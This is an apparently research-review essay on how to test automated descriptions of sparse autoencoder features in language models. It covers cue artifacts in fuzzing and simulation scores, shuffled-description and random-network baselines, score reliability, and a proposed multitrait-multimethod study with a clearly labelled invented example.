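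In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), a language model read descriptions of the features found in one turn of a conversation and had to pick that turn out of ten texts. With the best set of features, it succeeded 95.0% of the time. The other nine texts were random, and the model used the descriptions together, so the result doesn't show whether any single description distinguishes its feature from another.

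### When features should share a label

Some collisions are accurate because the features do represent the same thing. Each layer of a language model adds to a running vector, the residual stream, that later layers can read. If an early layer computes that the subject is plural and a much later layer uses this information, SAEs trained on the layers in between may each have a feature for it, and "plural subjects" is the right label for all of them. Of the 106 labels that McCann found on more than one feature, 60 span at least two layers. McCann rightly counts features from different layers as distinct, since each SAE covers only one layer, but they may carry the same information. McCann accepts that some of this redundancy may be harmless and leaves separating it from real faults to later work.

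Separately trained SAEs also share features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared nine SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. About 65% of the features in one SAE had a counterpart in at least one of the others. A feature and its counterpart should usually get the same description, so it would be a mistake to penalize their descriptions for matching.

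Within a single dictionary, firing patterns are a better guide to whether features should share a description. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) sorts SAE features by how their activity overlaps. A feature is "merged" if it and another feature fire on practically the same tokens, a "parent" if another feature fires in only some of the cases where it does, a "child" if it fires in only some of the cases where another does, and otherwise "isolated". A shared label is right for merged features but usually a fault for a parent and child, because the child's description should say which of the parent's cases it fires in.

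McCann's test doesn't work when every text that activates a child feature also activates its parent, because no text activates the child alone and the tester can't draw any pairs. The tester could instead compare texts that activate both features with texts that activate only the parent. A good description of the child should yield higher probabilities for the texts that activate both.

Two features can also deserve different labels because they do different jobs. In Gemma 2, Marks and colleagues found features that detect whether a noun is singular or plural, and others that carry this information forward by staying active until the end of the noun phrase. The label "plural" fits features of both kinds, but a reader needs to tell them apart to understand how the model matches the verb to its subject.

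For other purposes, the distinctions between similar features don't matter. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On a balanced set of biographies, the version built on Pythia got the profession right only 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. The researchers reviewed the 67 features that contributed most, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and switched those off. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Switching off random features instead had almost no effect. A person doing this needs to recognize that a feature responds to gender, but doesn't need to tell one "she" feature from another, because all of them will be switched off.

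When it is unclear whether a shared label could be improved, a tester could replace the label with examples. The tester would give the scorer several texts that activate only one of the features and several that activate only the other, and have it sort new texts between the two. If it sorts them better than chance, the label leaves out a difference between the features. If it does no better than chance, even with plenty of examples, a more specific label probably wouldn't help.

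## Scores that come from the test procedure or from generic activity

A description can also score well for reasons unrelated to its wording. Choices about where to cut each passage, which tokens to mark and how to order the passages can reveal the answers. Scores may also reflect activation patterns that many units share. Both effects are forms of method variance, as when questionnaire scores partly reflect a habit of agreeing.

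### Counting the marks in a fuzzing test

In fuzzing, the scorer judges marked tokens. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked how well a simple rule that uses neither the description nor the passage could do on such tests. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 randomly chosen features of the language model GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't.

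The software marks more tokens in non-activating passages than in activating ones (3.6 on average, against 1.9). In an activating passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. A non-activating passage has no such tokens, so the software marks random ones, as many as the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. That average includes active tokens below the 30% cutoff, so the non-activating passages end up with more marks. In one run, every activating passage had one mark and every non-activating passage had two.

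A rule can score well by only counting the marks in a passage. It answers "no" if the passage has the number of marks that non-activating passages get, and "yes" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, while the language models that had read the descriptions averaged 0.838.

The rule has an unfair advantage because Chen supplies it with the number of marks that non-activating passages get. A version without this information returns "yes" when a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run, and it scored 0.905. Chen devised this version after seeing the data, then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, the original rule scored 0.981 against 0.794. The second version scored 0.837, but its lead was too uncertain to treat as a real difference.

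Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software. The reconstruction is probably right, because the same code reproduced the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 runs Chen checked. Delphi has a different flaw. It always marks the 25th token of a 32-token non-activating passage, but only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there. A rule that checks only this token scores 0.978. SAEBench shows its passages without marks, so neither rule works on it.

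There is a limit to what any rule of this kind can achieve. Let $q_+$ be the probability that the rule returns "yes" for an activating passage and $q_-$ the probability that it does so for a non-activating one. Then

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12\,(1+q_+-q_-)\le\tfrac12\,(1+TV),$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, measures how much the mark patterns of the two kinds of passage differ. It is 0 if the patterns are equally common in both and 1 if they never overlap. A tester who gives both kinds of passage the same distribution of marks therefore reduces every such rule to 0.5, which is chance.

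### Centred peaks and sequence order

Neuronpedia's passages for the GPT-2 dictionary are 17 tokens long, and the software cuts them to put the strongest activation in the middle. The strongest activation does fall there in 91.3% of the activating passages. In fuzzing, a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scores 0.979.

The same cue would inflate simulation scores. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. Features with nothing else in common all seem to respond most strongly to the ninth token, only because of how the software crops the text. Chen also trained a small model to predict activations on these passages. It scored 0.526 with the descriptions and 0.438 without them, so most of its score did not depend on the descriptions.

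The tests in OpenAI's 2023 neuron data use top-and-random sampling, and the files list the five most strongly activating passages first, so a passage's position shows which kind it is. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 was not given the order, so it can't have used it, but the comparison shows how high a score could be if the predictions only separated top passages from random ones.

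Chen splits the simulation score to make this visible:

$$r=r_w\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}+r_b\sqrt{B\hat B}.$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within passages, computed after subtracting each passage's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the predicted and real passage averages. $B$ is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between passages, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. A scorer that predicts one constant value per passage has $\hat B=1$, so the first term vanishes and its score can't exceed $\sqrt{B}$. In OpenAI's data, $\sqrt{B}$ averaged 0.288. GPT-4's overall score was lower than a scorer would get by predicting every passage's average perfectly without knowing which tokens activate the neuron.

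A description that names the topic of the top passages should earn some credit for separating passages. But readers can't tell from the total score whether the description also identifies the right tokens, so Chen recommends also reporting the part of the score that comes from within passages.

### Do the scorers use these cues?

A cue can be present without affecting the scores, so Chen tested for an effect by giving each non-activating passage the marks of an activating passage of the same length and rescoring the 500 features. The counting rule fell to 0.499 and the middle-token rule to 0.494. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models behind the stored scores, changed by only −0.001 from 0.861 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003), so it had not come from the marks. Gemma 3 27B improved by 0.028 without the cues, although a quarter of its responses were unusable.

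The evidence on Gemini 2.0 Flash is less reassuring. The model accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked than when it was marked. Passages with an unmarked middle token may be harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate on the same passages fell by only 4 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Neither model's judgments seemed to depend on the number of marks.

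Chen also tested whether the position cue changes which features score best, and found no evidence that it does. Across 49 features, scores on the stored passages had a rank correlation of 0.732 with scores on new passages that lacked the cue. However, the test may not be sensitive enough to rule out an effect. When Chen planted a position cue on half the features in real data, the test detected no harm in any of 200 tries, though the planted cue had barely changed the ranking.

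The published fuzzing scores of two Gemma 2 9B dictionaries differ by 0.03. Removing the mark cues changed the difference in Llama's scores by only 0.004. This is weak support for the published ordering, because Llama's scores did not reproduce it even before the cues were removed. Chen's results do not show that any published ranking of features or dictionaries is wrong, but they make absolute scores hard to interpret, because 0.84 is unimpressive on a test where counting marks can give 0.97.

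### The shuffled-description control

A simple check is to score a unit on the same passages with a description written for another unit, which gives a shuffled score. Any part of the original score that comes from the marks, the position of the peak or the order of the passages will remain. The part that comes from the description should disappear, unless the other description happens to fit too. Chen counts a score as evidence about a description only if it beats every rule that ignores the description and the shuffled score does not beat them all.

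For a fair test, Chen cut new 64-token passages for 49 GPT-2 features so that the peak fell at a random position. Each feature normally had five activating passages and five random ones. Predicting the middle token now gave a correlation of only 0.003. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that chooses among preset answers instead of generating text. Chen also ran it on OpenAI's 400 neurons, and ran open models for comparison:

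| Scorer | Units | Real description | Shuffled description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 49 features | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Jev | 400 neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 features | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Qwen3 8B | 400 neurons | 0.072 | 0.030 |

Jev scored higher with the real description for 46 of the 49 features and 334 of the 400 neurons. Qwen3's score was small, and about two fifths of it remained with the wrong descriptions. Two other open models scored no higher with real descriptions than with shuffled ones, so their scores gave no detectable information about the descriptions. Comparing real and shuffled descriptions therefore tests the scorer as well as the description.

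Exchanging descriptions between units is the easiest discriminant test to run. It compares a unit's value on the validity diagonal with another value from the same column of the cross-prediction table. The results are also evidence against one kind of generic activity as the source of the scores. If most of the descriptions had predicted a pattern common to many units, such as firing on rare words, exchanging them would have left much of the score intact.

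Randomly chosen descriptions rarely test a feature against its near neighbours. If a feature in a dictionary of 131,000 has ten near neighbours, a random description will belong to one of them about once in 13,000 draws. In the earlier example, "transport" would pass the control for the train unit because the other two descriptions fit that unit far worse. The overlap with the ferry unit would appear only if the tester happened to give the ferry unit that description. A tester can make the control harder by taking the wrong descriptions from near neighbours. McCann's discrimination score goes further by using passages chosen because the neighbours differ on them.

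### Random networks

Shuffling tests whether the description matters. Another baseline tests whether the network's training matters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
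- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input)
- a control in which a token gets a new random vector every time it occurs

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored descriptions for 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. The control's low score suggests that Llama's scores did not come from the marks alone, assuming the control's passages contained similar cues.

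The high scores are a fault only if random networks have no features that a description could fit. They probably do have some. A random network still gives each token the same starting vector every time, so information about which token it is reading can survive the random layers. For a purely linear layer, this is easy to show. Suppose the input is $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol\epsilon$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a list of mostly inactive causes, $D$ holds their directions and $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

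$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\mathbf{z}+W\boldsymbol\epsilon.$$

The same sparse causes are still present, represented by new directions that an SAE may be able to find. Heap and colleagues also ran small experiments with nonlinear layers, which suggested that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine which effect explains the main result.

One feature from an untrained Pythia model fired on the word "papers", and its description named that word. A high score would be correct because the description fits the feature, but it would not show that the model had learned anything about papers.

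Heap and colleagues found a difference between the networks that the average score did not show. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread increased in later layers of the trained model, while features in the random versions tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still had high-scoring descriptions.

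Some of the published examples raise doubts about the descriptions themselves. A feature in a randomized network fired on the token "lat", but Llama described it as "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". This description would fit a large share of English words. Neither an average over 100 features nor a comparison of trained and random networks shows how many descriptions are this vague.

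### Random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. One version kept the decoder directions close to their random starting values, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Another froze the encoder, which determines when each feature fires. GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each SAE, then classified 50 activating and 50 random passages per feature.

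On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE with restricted decoder directions averaged 0.88 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high interpretability scores don't guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features. They also tested four types of SAE on artificial data with known features, and three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

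The near-tie at 0.88 and 0.90 is less surprising given how much the restricted SAE could still learn. Its encoder trained freely, so it could learn when its features should fire. Its directions were also only partly random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction that would be useful to learn, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Two random directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. This is a more informative baseline for descriptions of what activates a feature, and ordinary SAEs clearly beat it.

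The interpretability comparison also comes from a single training run, and it uses random negatives, which even broad descriptions can easily rule out. A test against near neighbours might separate the two SAEs, or it might show that the ordinary SAE's descriptions are no more specific than the other SAE's.

### Scores that change with the settings

Even a test without cues needs to give similar results when someone repeats it. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this for roughly 250 features per experiment, changing one setting at a time. They used the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. An ICC of 1 means that each feature keeps its score when the setting changes, and a value near 0 means that the scores hardly separate the features at all. The results for Pythia-160M were:

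| Setting changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Text corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Average scores varied much less between draws, so reporting only averages can hide this instability.

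Low values for the corpus are partly legitimate, because a feature for computer code may be hard to test on Wikipedia. This doesn't explain the low values for the random draw, and it poorly explains why rankings were just as unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both broad collections of text. Van der Ben and colleagues interpret fuzzing's low value for rewording as a sign that the scorer reacts to surface wording, but random variation in its answers would also lower the value. The ICC also depends on the sample, and would be low even with little noise if all the features had descriptions of similar quality.

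Averaging over several draws makes a score more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ draws as $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the reliability of one draw. Detection has a single-draw reliability of 0.18, so it would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. With only one draw, a difference between a feature and its neighbour could easily be due to the choice of passages. Averaging over many features reduces this noise, so the shuffled-description control can give a clear result for 49 features together even if the results for individual features are unreliable.

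Even a perfectly repeatable score can come from cues in the test procedure, such as those Chen found. If every run crops its passages around the peak, that cue raises the score every time and adds no variation between runs.

### One language model in both roles

Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. each used a single language model as both explainer and scorer. This could inflate scores if the model uses words in unusual ways. For example, it might describe a feature that fires mostly on chemistry as "technical terms", then interpret that phrase as referring mainly to chemistry when scoring. Shuffling the descriptions wouldn't expose this, because the advantage depends on each feature keeping its own description.

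Some evidence suggests that descriptions don't depend on this kind of private understanding. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, Jev scored 0.197 using descriptions that GPT-4 had written, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. Jev had access to each full passage, while GPT-4 had only the text up to each token. When Chen removed this advantage on 100 neurons, Jev's score fell by only 0.002. However, OpenAI's public data may have been in Jev's training set.

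Van der Ben and colleagues changed the explainer while keeping Gemini Flash as the scorer, and detection scores stayed fairly consistent. Directly measuring the advantage of using the same model as explainer and scorer would require at least two models, each serving in both roles. A researcher would then check whether each model scores its own descriptions higher than the other model does, after allowing for general differences in skill. None of these four studies did this.

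### Scoring without descriptions

Leaving out the description also avoids the explainer's tendencies. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) does this with an odd-one-out task. The judge sees five short passages, four that activate a feature and one that activates only other features, and has to find the exception.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. About a third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so language models can do much of this work.

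The task measures whether a feature's activating passages have something recognizable in common. It can help locate a problem, though it can't establish which description is right. If people easily find the exception but the description scores poorly, the problem is probably the description. If the description scores poorly and people also struggle to find the exception, the feature may have no clear pattern to describe.

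Paulo and Belrose also tried a cheaper method, which uses a small embedding model to check whether a passage resembles the feature's activating passages more than its non-activating ones. The correlations between methods were:

| | Human odd-one-out | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human odd-one-out | 1 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Embedding model, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Embedding model, not fine-tuned | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

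The correlation of 0.77 between human judgments and fuzzing may partly reflect their similar test procedures rather than convergent validity. Only one of the two methods uses descriptions, but in both the judge sees marked tokens, with randomly chosen marks on the non-activating passages. Detection uses no marks, and it agrees much less with the human judgments.

The embedding model follows the same pattern. The original version, which Paulo and Belrose suspect couldn't interpret the marks, agreed more with detection than with fuzzing. After fine-tuning on marked passages, it agreed far more with fuzzing. Some of this agreement may come from the shared format, but some may be legitimate, because the marks carry information about which tokens activate the feature. The fine-tuning data also came only from features that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, which makes the model less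 independent of those methods.

Repeating the odd-one-out task without marks would show how much its agreement with fuzzing depends on the marks. Taking the odd passage from those that activate a similar feature would also test whether judges can tell the two features apart. If they could, a good description would have to state the difference.

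## Building a multitrait-multimethod study of feature descriptions

Nobody appears to have published a multitrait-multimethod matrix of feature descriptions, although the parts for one already exist. A modest study could take 30 features from one dictionary, record their activations on 3,000 passages, and have a scorer apply all 30 descriptions to every passage. The statistics are simple, but it is hard to choose features and passages that could expose a bad description.

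### Choosing the features

Psychologists usually have a theory about which traits should differ. A dictionary of features comes with no such theory, but a researcher can use the features' recorded activity to choose which ones to compare. The 30 features could form ten groups of three, each containing a target drawn at random, the feature whose activity overlaps most with the target's, and a feature with a similar description but little overlap. Members of the other groups then serve as distant neighbours. The third feature in each group covers cases like plural nouns in algebra and plural nouns in medical writing, which a search for overlapping activity would miss.

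Drawing the target features at random is safer than picking the ones that seem most important. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features whose removal (ablation) changes the model's output a lot often just reconstruct one dominant component of the activations and differ between training runs. A study that used such features would find them all alike, even if their descriptions differed.

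### A common set of passages

Each feature has to fire on enough of the shared passages, which rules out a purely random sample. Suppose the researcher runs a million passages through the model and each feature fires on 1,000 of them. The researcher could take 50 passages that activate each feature, with activations ranging from weak to strong, and another 1,500 at random from those that activate none of the 30 features. Neither group can include passages that the explainer saw.

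This sample makes the features look far more common than they are. Weighting can correct for that. Each activating passage stands for 20 in the full million, and each of the others for about 650. (A passage that activates two of the features had two chances of being selected, so it gets a smaller weight.) But weighting also makes the correlations noisier. A description that fits its own feature's passages and nothing else has a weighted correlation of 1. If it also fits one of the 1,500 other passages, that passage counts as much as 32 activating ones, and the correlation drops to about 0.78.

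Unweighted correlations are steadier than weighted ones and still compare every description on the same passages, but they apply only to the enriched sample, so it makes sense to report both. Adding passages that a quick text search flags as likely to fit the descriptions would also steady the weighted correlations, provided the researcher records each passage's chance of selection.

### Methods that give a value for every passage

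| Method | Value for each passage | What it shares with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activation | The feature's highest activation in the passage | The model and SAE, with the counterpart feature |
| Prediction from the description | The activation that the scorer predicts | The wording of the description, with the rating |
| Rating of the concept | How clearly people, or a classifier, find the concept in the passage | The wording of the description, with the prediction |
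| Probe | Output of a classifier trained on the model's activations to detect the concept | The ratings it learned from, and the model's activations |
| Counterpart feature | Highest activation of the best match in another SAE run | Nearly everything, with the recorded activation |

Campbell and Fiske wanted methods that differ as much as possible, and some of these pairs are poor by that standard. Agreement between the scorer's predictions and people's ratings shows that the scorer reads the description as people do, but it doesn't test the feature itself. Agreement between a feature and its counterpart is closer to reliability than to validity. The most useful comparison is between recorded activation and any method that starts from the description.

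Probes need their own control because a flexible enough probe can learn almost any labels. Mechanistic Validity recommends training the same probe on a control task with meaningless labels. In its illustration, a probe scores 90% on syntax and 85% on the control, so only the 5-point difference counts as evidence about the model.

A second scorer is worth adding, ideally one from a different company than the explainer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which tests personality questionnaires on language models, takes a similar precaution and never uses a judge to rate models from its own provider. Human ratings can cover fewer passages, since even 200 passages require 6,000 ratings for 30 descriptions.

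### Reliabilities and confidence intervals

Running the model twice on a passage gives the same activation, so the recorded activations have a reliability of practically 1. The scorer's predictions are less reliable, and their reliability can be measured by asking the scorer again with reworded instructions.

Correcting for this unreliability never changes which feature a description fits best, because every entry in a row of the cross-prediction table uses the same predictions. It can, however, change which description fits a feature best. Suppose two descriptions correlate 0.64 and 0.58 with a feature, and their predictions have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The corrected correlations are 0.67 and 0.75. The second description fits the feature better, but its uncorrected correlation is lower because the scorer applies it less consistently.

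Confidence intervals have to allow for dependence between texts. Three thousand passages of 32 tokens contain 96,000 tokens, but neighbouring tokens share a topic and often a sentence. With an intraclass correlation of only 0.1 within passages, the average over these tokens would be about as precise as one over 23,000 independent tokens. Using one value per passage avoids this problem, but the values may still be dependent because several passages may come from the same document.

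The researcher can estimate confidence intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which means drawing whole documents at random with replacement, recomputing the matrix, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results gives the interval. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used the same method with 53 language models, resampling whole model families because related models get similar scores. To compare two correlations, the researcher needs the interval for their difference, because correlations computed from the same passages can differ reliably even when their separate intervals overlap.

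The study also requires many tests. With 30 features, each value on the validity diagonal is compared with 29 others in its row and 29 in its column, for a total of 1,740 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, about 87 would look significant even if no real differences existed. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) raises the same problem with the usual ways of validating features, none of which controls the share of false discoveries.

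### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. They cover three features, 1,000 independent passages and two methods (recorded activation and prediction from the description). Each row is a description, and the bold value marks the feature it was written for.

| Description | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | **0.62** | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| "plural nouns in scientific text" | 0.31 | **0.64** | 0.04 |
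| "words in formal writing" | 0.33 | 0.36 | **0.35** |

The correlations within each method are:

| | Features 1 and 2 | Features 1 and 3 | Features 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Predictions | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

A standard pipeline would report 0.62, 0.64 and 0.35, and "plural nouns" would seem about as good as "plural nouns in scientific text". All three values are well above zero, so the descriptions pass Campbell and Fiske's convergence test.

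Next, each bold value should be the highest in its row and column. "Plural nouns" passes by 0.04. For 1,000 passages, the textbook formula for two correlations that share a variable gives a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.09 for this difference, so the description may not separate the two features. The formula assumes normally distributed values, but sparse activations are not normally distributed, so a real study should use the bootstrap instead. "Plural nouns in scientific text" does much better, with a correlation of 0.64 for its own feature and 0.31 for Feature 1.

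"Words in formal writing" fails because it fits Feature 2 slightly better (0.36) than its own feature, Feature 3 (0.35). The failure is only in the row. In the column for Feature 3, the other two descriptions score 0.05 and 0.04, so neither can replace it, and Feature 3 needs a new description.

Each bold value should also exceed the correlations between its feature and the other features when the same method measures both. All three values pass this test for the recordings, since 0.62 and 0.64 are above 0.40, and 0.35 is above Feature 3's highest correlation, 0.03. All three fail for the predictions, because the two descriptions of plural nouns correlate more strongly with each other (0.70) than with the features they describe, and "words in formal writing" correlates more strongly with "plural nouns in scientific text" (0.50) than with its own feature (0.35).

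Last, the pattern of relationships among the features should be the same throughout. Features 1 and 2 are the closest pair in the recordings, in the predictions, and in the three values above the diagonal of the cross-prediction table. Below the diagonal, however, they are the most distant pair (0.31, against 0.33 and 0.36), because the description "words in formal writing" fits all three features about equally.

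### Does 0.70 mean method variance?

Campbell and Fiske would put the rise from 0.40 to 0.70 down to the shared method. Perhaps the scorer gives high predictions to any passage that looks technical, whichever description it has in front of it. But descriptions have a complication that questionnaires mostly lack, which is that one can contain another. Every plural noun in scientific text is a plural noun. If a share $s$ of passages fits the broad description and a fraction $q$ of those also fits the narrow one, a scorer that makes no mistakes produces predictions that correlate at

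$$\sqrt{\frac{q\,(1-s)}{1-qs}}.$$

With $s=0.05$ and $q=0.5$, this comes to 0.70. So the 0.70 could come entirely from the wording, with no method variance.

The second scorer can show whether the correlation comes from the descriptions or from the original scorer. One model applies "plural nouns" and the other applies "plural nouns in scientific text". If their predictions still correlate at about 0.70, the descriptions overlap. If the correlation falls to, say, 0.45, the other 0.25 came from the original scorer's biases. The two scorers could still share a bias, so it is useful to have people rate at least some of the passages.

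Strong agreement between scorers doesn't prove that they share a bias, though. In *EVIDIAL*, a study of language models that judge evidence of depression in dialogues, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate that judges who each make independent errors 5% of the time on a balanced yes-or-no question would still correlate at 0.81, because they are mostly right.

### What to expect without a theory

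The recordings can also supply the missing theory of which features should differ. Suppose a description correlates $p$ with its own feature, and that feature correlates $c$ with another one. If the description's errors are uncorrelated with the other feature, the formula behind the correlation limit reduces to $pc$, which is the correlation the description should have with the other feature merely because the two features fire together. Any correlation above $pc$ is overlap that the relationship between the features doesn't explain.

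| Description | Other feature | Observed | Expected ($pc$) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | Feature 2 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| "plural nouns in scientific text" | Feature 1 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| "words in formal writing" | Feature 1 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| "words in formal writing" | Feature 2 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

"Plural nouns in scientific text" now looks nearly as distinct as its feature allows. The 0.31 seemed high only because Features 1 and 2 overlap. The method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance that two features should differ, and it doesn't penalise descriptions for similarities between the features. It can't show which differences are worth describing, because that depends on what the descriptions are for.

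### Subtracting generic activity

"Words in formal writing" might be a poor description of Feature 3, or it might describe Feature 3 passably and also pick up a pattern common to most of the dictionary. To check, the researcher averages the standardised activations of many features outside the study for each passage. Call this average $g$. The correlation between a description $d$ and a feature $x$ with $g$ held constant is

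$$r_{dx\cdot g}=\frac{r_{dx}-r_{dg}\,r_{xg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{dg}^2)(1-r_{xg}^2)}}.$$

Continuing the invented example, suppose that "words in formal writing" correlates 0.60 with $g$, and that Features 1, 2 and 3 correlate 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 with it. Controlling for $g$ changes the description's correlations with the three features from 0.33, 0.36 and 0.35 to 0.08, 0.09 and 0.40, so the description now correlates much more with its own feature, Feature 3, than with the other two. A better description would name what remains after the text's general formality is removed.

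If scores are centered by subtracting an average, it matters that the average comes from features outside the matrix. Xu and colleagues built an MTMM matrix with nine symptoms as traits and five language-model judging protocols as methods. The same symptom correlated 0.738 across protocols, compared with 0.309 for different symptoms under the same protocol. When they subtracted each person's own average, the figures became 0.620 and −0.069, and they rightly warn against taking the negative value at face value. Subtracting the average of a person's 45 scores forces the adjusted scores to sum to zero. If the adjusted scores have equal variances and the same symptom correlates at 0.62, different symptoms have to correlate at about −0.09 on average, so much of the apparent gain in discrimination comes from the subtraction itself.

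A researcher could instead remove the first principal component, the single pattern that accounts for the most variance. Desai and colleagues suggest this for AI benchmarks, where a general ability may dominate, much as model size did in the data Kearns analysed. If a study uses 30 features chosen in groups of similar features, the first component of its own matrix might reflect one of those groups, so this component too should be calculated from features outside the study.

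### Vagueness, redundancy and shared method

| Cause | Pattern in the matrix | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Vague description | A description fits features that seldom fire together | Find passages that fit it but don't activate its feature |
| Redundant features | Recorded activations correlate near 1, and the two columns are almost identical | Search for passages that activate only one of them |
| Shared scorer | Predictions correlate more than the wording implies | Give the two descriptions to different scorers |
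| Generic activity | Most descriptions fit most features moderately well | Hold the average activity of outside features constant |

When two features are redundant, $c$ is near 1, so a description should fit both equally well and the excess is near zero. A matrix could therefore sort the many shared labels McCann counted into harmless and harmful ones.

Different problems can produce the same pattern of scores. With a single scorer, a vague description gets the same scores as a precise one whose qualifiers the scorer ignores. If every plural noun in the sample came from a scientific paper, Features 1 and 2 might look redundant, and their descriptions would do equally well. No statistic can recover a distinction between features if the sample has no passages on which they differ. And if formality is the pattern that most features share, then "words in formal writing" is both a vague description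 of Feature 3 and an accurate description of generic activity.

### The nearest existing work

Oikarinen and colleagues have already filled in tables of this shape, for a different purpose. They took neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. They scored every neuron with every candidate description, then asked how reliably each scoring formula ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Averages over several image and language settings include:

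| Scoring formula | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| F1 or IoU | 0.81 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 0.66 |

The experiment tests formulas, with the right descriptions known in advance. A study of descriptions would instead fix the formula and compare the descriptions. The results still bear on how to run such a study. Top-and-random sampling, which most pipelines use, makes it harder to tell a right description from a wrong one. In the experiment, it cut the figure for correlation from 0.88 to 0.66.

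Mechanistic Validity proposes an MTMM matrix for circuits, which are sets of model components that together carry out a task. The circuits are the traits, and the techniques for finding them are the methods. This design is sounder than the site's table for SAE features, which varied the methods but had only one trait. The site requires correlations to be highest for the same circuit found by different methods, lower for different circuits found by the same method, and lowest for different circuits found by different methods.

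Campbell and Fiske never required the last step, and it is an odd requirement. If the methods added nothing of their own, different circuits would correlate equally whether or not the method was the same, so a perfect study would fail. Averages can also hide individual failures. In the invented example, the averages are 0.54, 0.35 and 0.28, which satisfy the rule even though the description "words in formal writing" fits another feature better than its own.

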